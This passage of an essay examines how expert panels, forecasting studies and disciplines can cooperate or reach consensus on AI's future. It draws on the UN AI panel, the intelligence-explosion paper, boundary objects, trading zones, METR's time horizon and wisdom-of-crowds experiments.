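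The panel's mandate is to document consensus and disagreement without prescribing policy. Its first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, appeared in July 2026. The members affirm their broad agreement, but none has to endorse every point. Ressa told reporters that the panel had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

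A panel can't easily document disagreement while leaving out whatever lacks broad consensus. In its passage on jobs, for example, the panel cites a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data showing almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. It treats the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. That may be right, but only the American figure is specific to young workers, as the panel presents the data, so age or research method could explain part of the gap. Some economists might also doubt that AI caused the American decline, a possibility the panel doesn't mention.

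| Body | Who chose the members | Main fields | How it handles disagreement | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI panel, 2008–09 | AAAI's president | Computer science | The chairs mention what "some panelists" wanted | Interim report |
| Puerto Rico meeting, 2015 | Future of Life Institute | Computer science, economics, law, philosophy | People can decline to sign | Open letter, research agenda |
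| Asilomar meeting, 2017 | Future of Life Institute | Computer science, economics, law, philosophy | The institute drops principles with under 90% support | 23 principles |
| Stanford's One Hundred Year Study | Standing committee | Computer science, with law and social science | One text for the whole panel | Report every five years |
| AAAI panel, 2025 | AAAI's president | AI research | A survey counts the people on each side | Report and survey |
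| International AI Safety Report | Governments nominate reviewers, not writers | Computer science, economics, policy | Writers decide which objections to accept | Two editions, with updates |
| UN panel | Secretary-General and General Assembly | Mostly computer science | Members needn't endorse every point | Annual report, shorter briefs |

### One sentence about progress to 2030

The pace of AI progress is among the most disputed subjects in the International AI Safety Report. Bengio and colleagues write that current trends are consistent with continued improvement. They consider it plausible that between now and 2030 progress could slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or "accelerate dramatically". A shortage of data or energy could cause a slowdown, and AI that speeds up AI research could cause an acceleration.

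This sentence excludes the views of anyone who is certain that AI progress has stalled or certain that it will become explosive. A government that takes the sentence seriously should prepare for more than one future and watch energy supplies and the automation of research for early signs of which one is coming.

However, people with very different forecasts can accept the same sentence. Suppose Ana gives the three outcomes, from slowest to fastest, 60%, 35% and 5%, and Ben gives them 5%, 35% and 60%. Both can accept the sentence, although Ben's probability of dramatic acceleration is 12 times Ana's. If a ministry would build an emergency plan only for dangers with a probability above 20%, it would build one under Ben's forecast but not under Ana's, so it could not use the agreed sentence to decide.

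Bengio seems aware of this problem. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, he explains that the team used new work by the Forecasting Research Institute and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, to offer more specific scenarios and forecasts.

### The climate panel's vocabulary

The IPCC gives its writers a fixed scale for probability. "Very likely" means at least 90% and "likely" at least 66%. "About as likely as not" covers 33% to 66%, "unlikely" means at most 33%, and "very unlikely" at most 10%. Writers use a separate scale for confidence, from very low to very high, which depends on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees.

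If Ana and Ben had to use these terms, they would both call continued progress at current rates "about as likely as not". They would disagree about dramatic acceleration, which Ana would call "very unlikely" and Ben "about as likely as not". They would have to print both judgments or explain why they couldn't choose between them, and the ministry would learn more from either than from the word "plausible".

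However, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues found that people tend to read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intends, and that printing the numbers beside the words helps. The bands are also wide, so "about as likely as not" covers both 34% and 65%. Climate scientists can base many of their probabilities on measurements and repeated simulations, whereas an AI panel that used the same terms for 2030 would mostly be labelling its members' opinions. Those labels would still expose disagreements, but readers might trust them as much as they trust the ones in climate reports.

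### Rival companies and one paper

In September 2026, people from competing AI companies signed the same paper. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Horvitz, now Microsoft's chief scientific officer, all signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). The other 19 authors include Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the philosopher Hilary Greaves and the economist Anton Korinek. Horvitz and another author, Sheila McIlraith, had served on the panel that doubted an intelligence explosion in 2009.

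In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that squeezes years of progress into months or less. They think AI systems are on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years. They claim only that this "could" cause an explosion, and they discuss diminishing returns, shortages of computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and slow processes such as training runs. They call the evidence on computing power mixed. A software-only explosion looks impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and nobody knows whether they do.

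Unlike the sentence about 2030, the paper comes with a calculation. Assume that AI does all the research and that computing power and data impose no limit. Software quality A then grows at the rate

dA/dt = c × A^(λ − β + 1).

As in GATE, λ measures how much extra research labour helps. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and c is a constant. Progress speeds up if r = λ/β is greater than 1. With the average of estimates from three areas of AI research, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of A takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take

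4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth of it would take about five weeks.

Chan and colleagues' 90% intervals for r in the three areas run from about 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of them include values below 1. If r is 0.73 and β stays at 1.01, each doubling takes about 21% longer than the last, and the ninth alone takes about 20 months. GATE's default values for software give a ratio of only 0.44, although GATE measures research effort by spending, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Chan and colleagues add that the estimates of r may be too high because they come from years in which computing power was also growing rapidly. They also list reasons r could be higher, such as improvements made after a model's initial training. The same equation can therefore describe an explosion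 or a slowdown, depending on r, and the signatories didn't have to say how probable either is.

The 22 signatories also agreed on a list of measures that governments "should consider". These include mandatory reports on how much AI research is automated, the option to pause particular projects in data centres, and limits on how far capabilities may rise in a given period. Signatories could agree that governments should consider such limits without supporting them. Their agreement on mandatory reports is more impressive, because some of them work for companies that would have to hand over the data.

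The same connection weakens the evidence. Anthropic is the source for the claim that AI completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March. Clark co-wrote another Anthropic report that the paper cites. People inside the companies know the most about this automation, but they also benefit if people believe their products are extraordinarily powerful. Outside auditors could check the figures, as the paper recommends.

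Other people's summaries lose much of the paper's careful wording. GovAI's web summary urges governments to develop ways to constrain an intelligence explosion, "such as by" setting "a speed limit on capabilities growth". The paper lists a speed limit as one of several requirements to consider. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reports that the signatories think self-improving models "will create" an intelligence explosion, then adds further down that they consider one far from certain. Busy officials are more likely to read a summary than the paper itself, where scientists may have spent weeks negotiating over the word "could".

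### What the panels changed

The clearest effects of these meetings have been on research. By Horvitz's own account, the 2009 panel led to the Stanford study. After the Puerto Rico meeting, Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million, and the institute funded 37 research projects that year.

Laws that exist because of a panel are much harder to find. California's legislature endorsed the 2017 Asilomar principles in 2018, but the resolution had no legal force. Bengio's team finished its first full report in time for the Paris summit of February 2025, where the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the joint declaration. The British government's AI Security Institute helps to run the report's secretariat, so a country can support the shared science without agreeing to a joint political statement. The UN panel's report went to all 193 member states before a conference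 in Geneva in July 2026, and The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* mentions a fuller report planned for next year. It is too early to expect results from either.

The September paper proposes that governments consider placing auditors inside AI companies. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to let independent evaluators examine their models, so if such auditing spreads, it can't be credited to the paper.

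### Minority views, selection and delay

Critics of consensus reports worry that the most alarming possibilities get left out. In 2007, for example, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. That range excluded rapid changes in the flow of polar ice because the writers found too little published research to estimate them. Michael Oppenheimer and his colleagues objected that the emphasis on consensus had obscured a serious danger. The writers had explained the omission, but people tend to remember only the range.

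A panel on AI could make the same mistake by leaving out explosive progress that most members doubt, or a plateau that most consider old-fashioned. The sentence about 2030 avoids this by including every possibility, but without ranking them. A better solution is to publish the members' separate estimates beside the agreed text, with the reasons of those who disagree most. AAAI's 2025 survey did part of this, and the UN panel's mandate would allow it.

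The choice of members can also determine what a panel concludes. AAAI asked computer scientists whether public fears about computer science were justified, and they mostly said no. The September paper has the opposite bias, since people who think an intelligence explosion is a distraction had little reason to join. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not take part. When governments nominate the members, it is harder for one group of researchers to control a panel. But governments choose members to balance countries, and 40 people from 37 countries may still include very few economists.

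The bodies also share many people. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and signed the September paper. Hinton advises on the safety report, and several of its writers, including Davidson, also signed the paper. Agreement among these texts is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be. However, selection doesn't explain everything, because at least one person's public position has shifted a long way. Horvitz chaired the skeptical panel in 2009 and signed the warning in 2026.

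Reports also go out of date. According to the United Nations panel, one study found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At those rates, it would grow threefold to eightfold between annual reports and, even at the slower rate, nearly 400-fold over the five years between Stanford's reports. Stanford's 2021 report came out more than a year before ChatGPT. On jobs, the UN panel gave a figure of roughly 15% for young Americans, and about a month later, in August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the gap at 19%.

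Panels have responded by publishing more often. Bengio's team issued its first "Key Update" in October 2025, between the two editions, and the UN panel promises updates during the year and short briefs on particular topics. But faster publication leaves less time for review. If a few writers finish a brief in a month, they can't say that experts from 30 countries back it unless those experts have had time to object.

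## The case for cooperating without agreement

Some historians and sociologists of science think that different groups can often work well together without reaching consensus, which can take an expert panel weeks for a single sentence. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, argue that scientific work requires cooperation but not consensus. If they are right, economists and computer scientists could plan for advanced AI without agreeing on how it will develop or how likely disaster is. They would need only something in common, such as a measure or a legal threshold, that each group could use for its own purposes.

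### How a museum worked with trappers

In 1908 Annie Alexander, heir to a Hawaiian sugar and shipping fortune, founded a museum of zoology at Berkeley and chose Joseph Grinnell as its director. Grinnell wanted to show how a changing environment drives evolution, so he needed detailed records of animals and their habitats over many decades. Alexander wanted to preserve a record of Californian wildlife before farms and towns replaced it. Amateur collectors enjoyed camping and hoped for recognition, the university wanted prestige, and backwoods trappers wanted money. Alexander complained that the trappers nearly always hit animals on the head when killing them, which broke the skulls.

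Grinnell gave collectors precise instructions for preserving and labelling animals, and had them record in a standard format where and when they caught each one. He didn't try to teach them evolutionary theory. Someone with no interest in evolution could follow the instructions, and biologists could still use the specimens and records.

Star and Griesemer call the shared items boundary objects. Each group can use such an object in its own way, but it stays stable enough for everyone to recognise it as the same thing. They found four kinds at the museum:

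- repositories, such as the collection of specimens, from which people take what they need;
- ideal types, such as the concept of a species, which fit no single animal exactly but are good enough for everyone;
- coincident boundaries, such as the outline of California, which collectors filled with trails and campsites and biologists with ecological zones;
- standardised forms, such as the collectors' records.

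Star (2010), in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, objected that later writers had concentrated on the flexibility of boundary objects and neglected the rest of the idea. It also covers how the groups organise their work, and how they move between a loose shared version of the object and precise local ones. A word is therefore not a boundary object just because everyone interprets it differently.

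### Trade between theorists and experimenters

The historian Peter Galison studied a similar problem in particle physics. Theorists, experimenters and instrument makers had different standards of evidence, and often attended different conferences and published in different journals. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn had argued that scientists with different basic theories can't fully translate each other's terms. If the same was true of these groups, it was hard to see how experimenters could test a theorist's prediction.

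In *Trading with the Enemy*, Galison draws on the anthropology of trade to explain how people can cooperate without agreement. Two people can swap a salt shaker for a statuette even if one considers the statuette sacred and the other just likes how it looks. They only have to agree on the exchange. Galison calls a setting where this happens a trading zone. People who trade regularly often develop a simplified common language, or pidgin, which may grow into a full language that children learn from birth. He sees biochemistry as a scientific language that developed this way.

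Two textbooks from the 1960s show how physicists cooperated. James Bjorken and Sidney Drell wrote one volume on quantum field theory for experimenters and another for theorists. The experimenters' volume gave rules for turning diagrams of particle collisions into predictions, while the theorists' volume contained the proofs and the difficult cases. An experimenter could calculate how likely a collision was without mastering the theory behind the rules.

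Galison's smallest example of a trading zone was a single number. Around 1990, mathematicians counting certain curves got 2,682,549,425, while string theorists using different methods got 317,206,375. Neither group understood the other's approach. Then the mathematicians found and corrected an error in their computer program and got the physicists' number. Joint papers, conferences and graduate programmes followed. The story is encouraging, but it depended on a number that the mathematicians could recompute. The concerned and skeptical groups of 2023 have no similar calculation to rerun to check their final median forecasts for an AI catastrophe, which were 20% and 0.12%.

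### Learning to talk like a physicist

From the mid-1990s, the sociologist Harry Collins immersed himself in the community of physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. By 2000 he was arguing with the director of LIGO, the American detector project, about whether its scientists understood noise well enough to build the full-sized machines. Collins was not a physicist, but he had learned to follow and join technical discussions. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call this interactional expertise, or fluency in the language of a field without the ability to practise in that field.

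Collins and Evans use a version of Turing's imitation game to test whether an outsider can talk like an insider. In a trial reported in 2006, Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same technical questions in writing. Of nine specialists who read the answers, seven couldn't tell who was who, and the other two took Collins for the physicist. This is good evidence that an outsider can learn the language of a field, but not that he can judge its future well. Collins and Evans also suggest that outsiders lose their fluency without regular contact with practitioners. In AI they would lose it quickly, since an economist who became fluent in 2022 and then lost touch would have missed most of what engineers now talk about.

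A group doesn't need every member to become fluent. *Trading zones revisited* (Collins, Evans and Gorman, 2017) describes "ambassadors" whom the gravitational-wave physicists sent to spend time with astronomers. The ambassadors could then tell their colleagues how astronomers would react to a plan. One physicist advised colleagues that the astronomers would rather receive too many alerts of possible detections than too few. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, nobody had this role or spent months learning how the other group worked before the two sides met.

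### Four kinds of trading zone

In 2007, Collins, Evans and Gorman sorted trading zones by whether the groups' cultures merge and how much pressure one group puts on the other.

| | Mostly voluntary | Mostly under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Cultures merge | Inter-language: chemists and biologists create biochemistry | Subversive: one group's language gradually replaces the other's |
| Cultures stay separate | Fractionated: groups share a boundary object, or learn each other's language | Enforced: galley slaves row without needing to know that they are moving a ship |

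They did not apply the scheme to AI, but each cell has plausible candidates there. Economists and technologists who build models like GATE may be starting an inter-language. A company that reports its computing power only because the law requires it belongs in the enforced cell. If economists came to judge every occupation by AI benchmark scores, that would fit the subversive cell. Groups that use one measure of AI progress for different purposes would fit the fractionated one.

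The enforced cell also includes a milder arrangement, in which an outsider delivers a specified product without understanding its purpose. For example, someone can install a seismometer near a detector without knowing that gravitational waves exist. Collins and colleagues once hired a software firm this way and regretted it, because the firm built only what the researchers could specify in advance. They eventually hired a programmer who joined the research team. They are pessimistic about large projects in which every discipline delivers a piece and the managers expect the pieces to fit. A risk modeller who collects one probability from each specialist and multiplies them is running a project of this kind.

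### Three readings of METR's time horizon

None of these scholars wrote about measures of AI progress, so applying their ideas to one is speculative. METR's time horizon is a good candidate because engineers, economists and governments all use it. METR gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software, that it has also timed skilled people on. It then fits a curve that relates the AI's success to the length of the task:

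chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. It doesn't measure how long the AI works, since an AI might finish a ten-hour task in minutes.

Engineers mainly want to know how fast AI is improving on a fixed set of tasks, and the horizon works well for that. Economists want to know how much labour AI can save. Regulators want a warning before a system can do something dangerous. These aims are likely but don't come from a survey. They show how two groups can misread the same number in opposite directions.

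An economist can't conclude from an eight-hour horizon alone that an AI can replace a day of skilled work, because the horizon doesn't measure how long people take to check the results. Suppose the AI succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person eight hours, and someone has to check every result and redo the failures. If checking takes one hour, the average task takes 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 hours of human time, which saves three hours. If checking takes five hours, the average is nine hours, and the firm would have done better without the AI. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, with much weaker systems than today's, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they were allowed to use AI.

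A regulator can make the opposite mistake by assuming that an AI can't do tasks beyond its horizon. If an AI succeeds at a harmful task only 10% of the time, an attacker who can make five independent attempts has a 41% chance of at least one success. The horizon therefore tends to overstate an AI's usefulness to a firm that needs reliability and understate its usefulness to someone who needs to succeed only once.

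The first error can be surprisingly large. Suppose a hypothetical system has a ten-hour horizon and succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks. If the curve holds that far, the system would reach 99% only on tasks of about three minutes.

### Compute thresholds and detailed scenarios

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Different disciplines can use this threshold while interpreting it differently. An engineer may treat it as a rough guide to capability, an economist as a sign that the developer can afford to comply, and a regulator as a test that officials can check. People worried about discrimination and people worried about extinction can both want extra duties for developers of models above it.

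However, the threshold can become a less reliable guide to danger over time. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by two thirds each year, a developer can match a 10²⁵-operation model two years later with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the threshold. An official who mistakes the threshold for a measure of danger would overlook the new model. The Act allows the European Commission to adjust the threshold and to designate smaller models, so someone has to keep checking whether the threshold still indicates danger.

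Detailed scenarios offer another way to work together without a common forecast. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, warns that some proposals seem good at first but fail "scenario scrutiny", in which the planner traces their effects step by step. A ministry could test the same plan against *AI 2027* and a slower future without deciding which is more likely. But a detailed scenario makes many specific claims that readers might reject, so it is harder to share than Star and Griesemer's ideal types, which are easy to share because they are vague.

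### The same policy for different reasons

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed in 2021 that people in AI policy should agree on what to do without having to agree on why. They worried about a split between researchers who study harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, and those who fear much more powerful future systems. They took the idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who developed it in constitutional law. The countries behind the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for example, agreed on a list of rights without sharing a philosophy of rights. Stix and Maas recommend such agreements when a practical problem is urgent and the deeper dispute is unlikely to end soon.

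Stix and Maas give limits on AI surveillance as an example. One person may support a law limiting it because companies and governments already use such tools to influence people, while another may support the same law for fear that a future regime could use AI to keep its values in force indefinitely. Stix and Maas see similar openings for cooperation in military AI, disinformation and the publication of research that others could misuse.

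Their historical evidence is weaker. They argue that a public feud in 2003 hurt nanotechnology, and that scientists who worked together helped bring about the 1972 treaty on missile defences. But those scientists had come to share a theory of nuclear deterrence as well as a policy. A better example is the joint statement by the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams, who agreed on several policies while expecting very different futures.

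Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas also find in *Views on AI aren't binary* (2024) that the two camps support many of the same policies and that neither trusts technology companies to act responsibly. Yet when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, researchers who study AI's present harms attacked it for focusing on speculative dangers. They objected to the letter's reasons for a pause, which an incompletely theorised agreement would have left out.

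Stix and Maas accept that these agreements are stopgaps. The allies may fall out when circumstances change, because they never settled how far their agreement extends. They may also choose a policy too early, when further argument would have led both sides to prefer another.

### When a shared term hides the dispute

According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *How I Approach AI Policy* (2025), people in AI policy mean radically different things by "artificial intelligence". Some expect systems that can do all human intellectual work, and others refuse to take that possibility seriously. Two officials could agree on an "AI strategy" and not realize they had planned for different technologies until they divided the budget.

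Academic terms can hide problems too. Collins and Evans complain about "lite" uses of "trading zone" and "boundary object", in which writers name the concept without finding out how the groups actually cooperate. The same objection applies to the time horizon until someone studies how each profession uses it.

Stix and Maas reply that agreements should stay close to concrete policies. A certification scheme with named safety tests commits people to something specific, whereas people can endorse "responsible AI" without noticing that they still disagree. Shared measures also need to be specific. A zoologist told Star and Griesemer that a specimen without a label is "just dead meat", and a time horizon is similarly of little use without its success rate and type of task.

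### Who sets the terms

Grinnell decided what the collectors had to record, and they had to meet his standards to get money or scientific recognition. Star and Griesemer admit that their account favours the museum's managers, who left better records. In AI, the people who build and test the systems usually choose the tasks used to measure them. An economist who wants to know whether AI makes hospitals run better has to use those tasks or pay for another measure.

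Bringing everyone into one room may bring out fewer perspectives. Researchers at Cardiff University compared focus groups of similar people with a mixed roundtable on the same medical treatments. More perspectives emerged in the focus groups, because the patients' point of view came to dominate the roundtable. The University of Waterloo's *Interactional Expertise* argues that if people must sound like traditional experts to count as having interactional expertise, the test may exclude the outsiders whose knowledge it was supposed to recognise. Collins and Evans answer that without some independent test, anyone could claim the right to join a technical debate just by using the term "interactional expertise".

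Galison responds to the worry about power by arguing that the weaker group often changes the stronger one. In the Second World War, prestigious physicists ran the American radar programme and worked with radio engineers of much lower standing. The engineers simplified complicated devices by considering only what went in and what came out. The physicist Julian Schwinger learned this habit from them and later used it in the work on quantum electrodynamics that won him a Nobel Prize. But the physicists needed the engineers to build radar for the war, whereas an AI company can train its next model without help from labour economists or arms control scholars. It may take a law to make the company work with them, and the exchange would then no longer be voluntary.

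### When the decision depends on a number

Bristow and colleagues trace many of the disputes between the two camps to a single disagreement about how likely AI systems are to escape human control. People who disagree about this also disagree about how to divide resources and which regulations are proportionate, and they cannot settle those questions by adopting a shared form or measure.

Watney, in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, replies that people buy fire extinguishers without expecting a fire, so nobody has to believe in a very fast AI takeoff to prepare for one. This is right about cheap precautions. Suppose a safety rule would cut the probability of an AI catastrophe by a tenth, and a government values avoiding the catastrophe at $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output. If the rule costs $5 billion, it is worth having whenever the probability is above

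$5 billion ÷ (0.1 × $100 trillion) = 0.05%.

Both groups' final medians in the 2023 project are higher than that, so a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant could support the rule without discussing their forecasts. If the rule costs $500 billion, the break-even probability is 5%, and they would vote differently. Valuing the catastrophe at ten times as much lowers the break-even probability to 0.5%, which is still between the two medians.

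## Does discussion make group estimates better or worse?

A government deciding on the $500 billion safety rule needs a probability of catastrophe, and must get it from people who disagree. Supporters of the six views disagree about whether those people should talk to each other first. Nobody could check whether the arguments in the 2022 tournament or the 2023 project improved the long-run forecasts. Psychologists can check whether discussion improves estimates in experiments, because they ask about facts they can look up, such as the height of a tower.

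### Why a group can be more accurate than its members

Suppose several people estimate a quantity whose true value is T. Call one person's estimate x and the group's mean m. That person's error has two parts:

x − T = (x − m) + (m − T).

Now square both sides and average over everyone. The cross term, 2(x − m)(m − T), averages to zero because deviations from a mean cancel out. The average of (x − m)² is the variance of the estimates, so after rearranging,

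group's squared error = members' average squared error − variance.

The social scientist Scott Page calls this the diversity prediction theorem. It is true of any set of numbers, whoever produced them. Suppose three people estimate 10, 20 and 60 when the true value is 40, and then discuss the question.

| Estimates | Mean | Group's squared error | Members' average squared error | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
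| 10, 20, 60 (before discussion) | 30 | 100 | 566.7 | 466.7 |
| All move to 30 | 30 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| All move to 15 | 15 | 625 | 625 | 0 |

If everyone moves to the mean, each person ends up at least as close to the truth as before, but the group's estimate is no better. If the two low guessers persuade the third and all three settle on 15, the group's estimate gets much worse. The members agree perfectly in both cases, so agreement alone can't show whether the discussion helped.

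Variety isn't valuable for its own sake, though. A wild guess increases the variance, but it also increases the members' average error.

### Seeing other people's numbers

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with 144 students in Zurich, in 12 groups of 12. The students sat alone at computers and answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, five times each. Between rounds they saw the group's average for two questions, everyone's estimates for another two, and nothing for the other two. They earned money for accurate estimates but not for agreeing with each other.

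A few students guessed far too high, so the average first guess for the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006 was 838, while the true figure was 198. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which is based on the average of the guesses' logarithms. It was 174.

When students saw other people's answers, their estimates converged and they became more confident, but the group's error barely fell. The true value tended to end up closer to the edge of the group's range, and sometimes outside it. A government consulting such a group would see close agreement and might not consider the right answer.

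But "undermine" is a strong word for this result. If the variance falls and the group's error stays the same, the members' average error must have fallen too, and Farrell's reanalysis confirmed that it did. The exchange therefore helps someone who consults only one member of the group, while someone who averages all the answers gains almost nothing and loses the spread of opinion that would have given them reason to be careful.

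Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, found a more favourable result with 1,360 people. They put 1,040 of them into 26 online networks of 40 and asked them questions such as how many candies were in a jar. In half the networks everyone had the same number of connections, and in the others one randomly chosen person had far more than anyone else. People in the networks first answered alone, then saw the average answer of those they were connected to, and could revise twice. The other 320 people revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

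*The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) reports that in the equal networks the spread of answers fell by 43%, the average member's error by 23% and the error of the group's mean by 10%. Without feedback, the average member's error fell by only 3% and the group's mean did not improve significantly. Becker argues that Lorenz's experiment was too small to detect an improvement of this size.

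The mean improved because people who started closer to the truth changed their answers less, which gave them more influence on the result. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, used the same tendency to get better estimates out of groups. To see how it works, suppose each of the three people in the table revises according to

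new estimate = a × own estimate + (1 − a) × average of the others.

If a is 0.5 for everyone, the mean stays at 30. But suppose the person who said 10, the least accurate of the three, has an a of 0.2, and the other two have 0.6. The new estimates are 34, 26 and 42, so the mean rises to 34 and the group's squared error falls from 100 to 36.

The networks with one dominant member did not reliably improve their estimates. When that member's first guess pulled the group towards the truth, the error of the group's mean estimate fell by 43%, and when it pulled the group away, the error rose by 19%. An organiser who doesn't know the answer can't tell in advance which will happen.

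Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, identifies this concentration of influence as the key network property affecting a crowd's accuracy. But Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that unequal influence tended to help when the first estimates included a few enormous ones.

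Suppose nine people correctly guess 100 and a tenth guesses 5,000, so the mean is 590. If one randomly chosen person's guess makes up a third of the group's answer and the mean makes up the rest, the answer has a 90% chance of falling to 427 and a 10% chance of rising to 2,060. This gamble does well under Almaatouq and colleagues' theory, which measures how often the group gets closer to the truth but not how far off it is when it fails. An organiser who took the median would get 100 without giving anyone extra influence.

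### What talking adds

The people in Lorenz's and Becker's experiments saw numbers but couldn't give reasons for them. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, let people talk. At a public event, 5,180 people each answered eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, on their own. They then formed groups of five to agree on answers to four of the questions, with one minute for each question. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again.

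The average of four groups' answers had a 49% smaller error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. A second chance to think doesn't explain the gain, because averaging the second answers to questions the groups hadn't discussed reduced the error by less than 3%.

In Navajas's experiment, discussion made estimates within each group more alike but moved the groups' averages further apart. The same happened with Group A and Group B in the pilot study of cyberattacks. The separation was useful in Navajas's experiment because the errors of different groups partly cancelled out. The average revised answer of five people from five different groups was more accurate than the average first answer of the whole auditorium. This suggests that an organiser with 20 experts should run several small discussions and average the results, instead of holding one large discussion.

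Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025), in *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, repeated the experiment in online chatrooms so that they could read what people wrote. The answers from the 125 groups of four had about 39% less error than the averages of their members' first answers. Some groups mainly exchanged numbers and picked something in the middle, while others worked out a new answer together. For example, a group might reason that the Eiffel Tower is about as tall as a 100-storey building with storeys 3.5 metres high. That gives an estimate of 350 metres, which is 26 metres too high.

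Groups that broke the problem down had smaller errors, though the correlation was weak (−0.20). In a second study, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues randomly assigned 60 groups either to break problems down or to combine their first estimates, and the groups that broke problems down were more accurate. A third study found that the advantage came from breaking problems down together rather than individually.

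The result gives some support to splitting forecasts about AI into steps. But people know roughly how high a storey is, and they have no comparable experience of AI systems seizing power. The steps towards a catastrophe may also be correlated in ways that the parts of a tower are not.

The effect of discussion also depends on the kind of question. For *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, Mercier and Claidière (2021) gave 1,958 people at science fairs in 11 French cities one problem each, to solve first alone and then with their neighbours. One problem asked the price of a candy if it and a baguette cost €1.10 together and the baguette costs €1 more than the candy. The right answer is five cents, but ten is tempting. On problems like this, discussion improved individual answers and the group's combined answer. On factual questions, such as the number of goals in the 2010 World Cup, it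 improved individual answers, and the combined answer improved or stayed about the same.

Anyone who understands why the candy costs five cents can prove it to a neighbour. In an earlier experiment by Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, the majority had the right answer to a logic or mathematics problem in 3 of 12 groups before discussion and in all 12 afterwards. Mercier and Claidière also asked how much compensation a worker should get for losing a little finger. They expected discussion to have no systematic effect on those answers, because none is demonstrably correct.

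### Facts that nobody mentions and groups that drift apart

Even good reasoners can't use information their colleagues don't share. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information, 83% of the groups chose the candidate with the most good qualities. In other groups, each member knew only some of that candidate's good qualities. Fewer than a quarter of those groups chose him, although the four members together had all the information.

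Part of the reason is that a fact is more likely to come up when more members know it. If each member of a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact they all know has a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30% for a fact only one of them knows. This is a problem for a mixed panel on AI, where an arms control scholar is useful mainly for knowing things the other members don't. An organiser can reduce the problem by asking each specialist, before the meeting, to write down the facts that the others probably don't know.

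Discussion can also push groups apart. In a 2007 study, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together 63 people from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. People talked in small groups from their own city about a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. In private answers afterwards, the Boulder groups were generally more liberal than before and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, and views within each group varied less.

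These questions are partly about values, so the study can't show that anyone became less accurate. It does suggest that experts who talk mainly to people who share their outlook will move further from everyone else. The experts in the 2022 tournament also talked among themselves at first, but their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI fell overall, so there is little sign that they became more extreme.

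### A public discussion of AI risk

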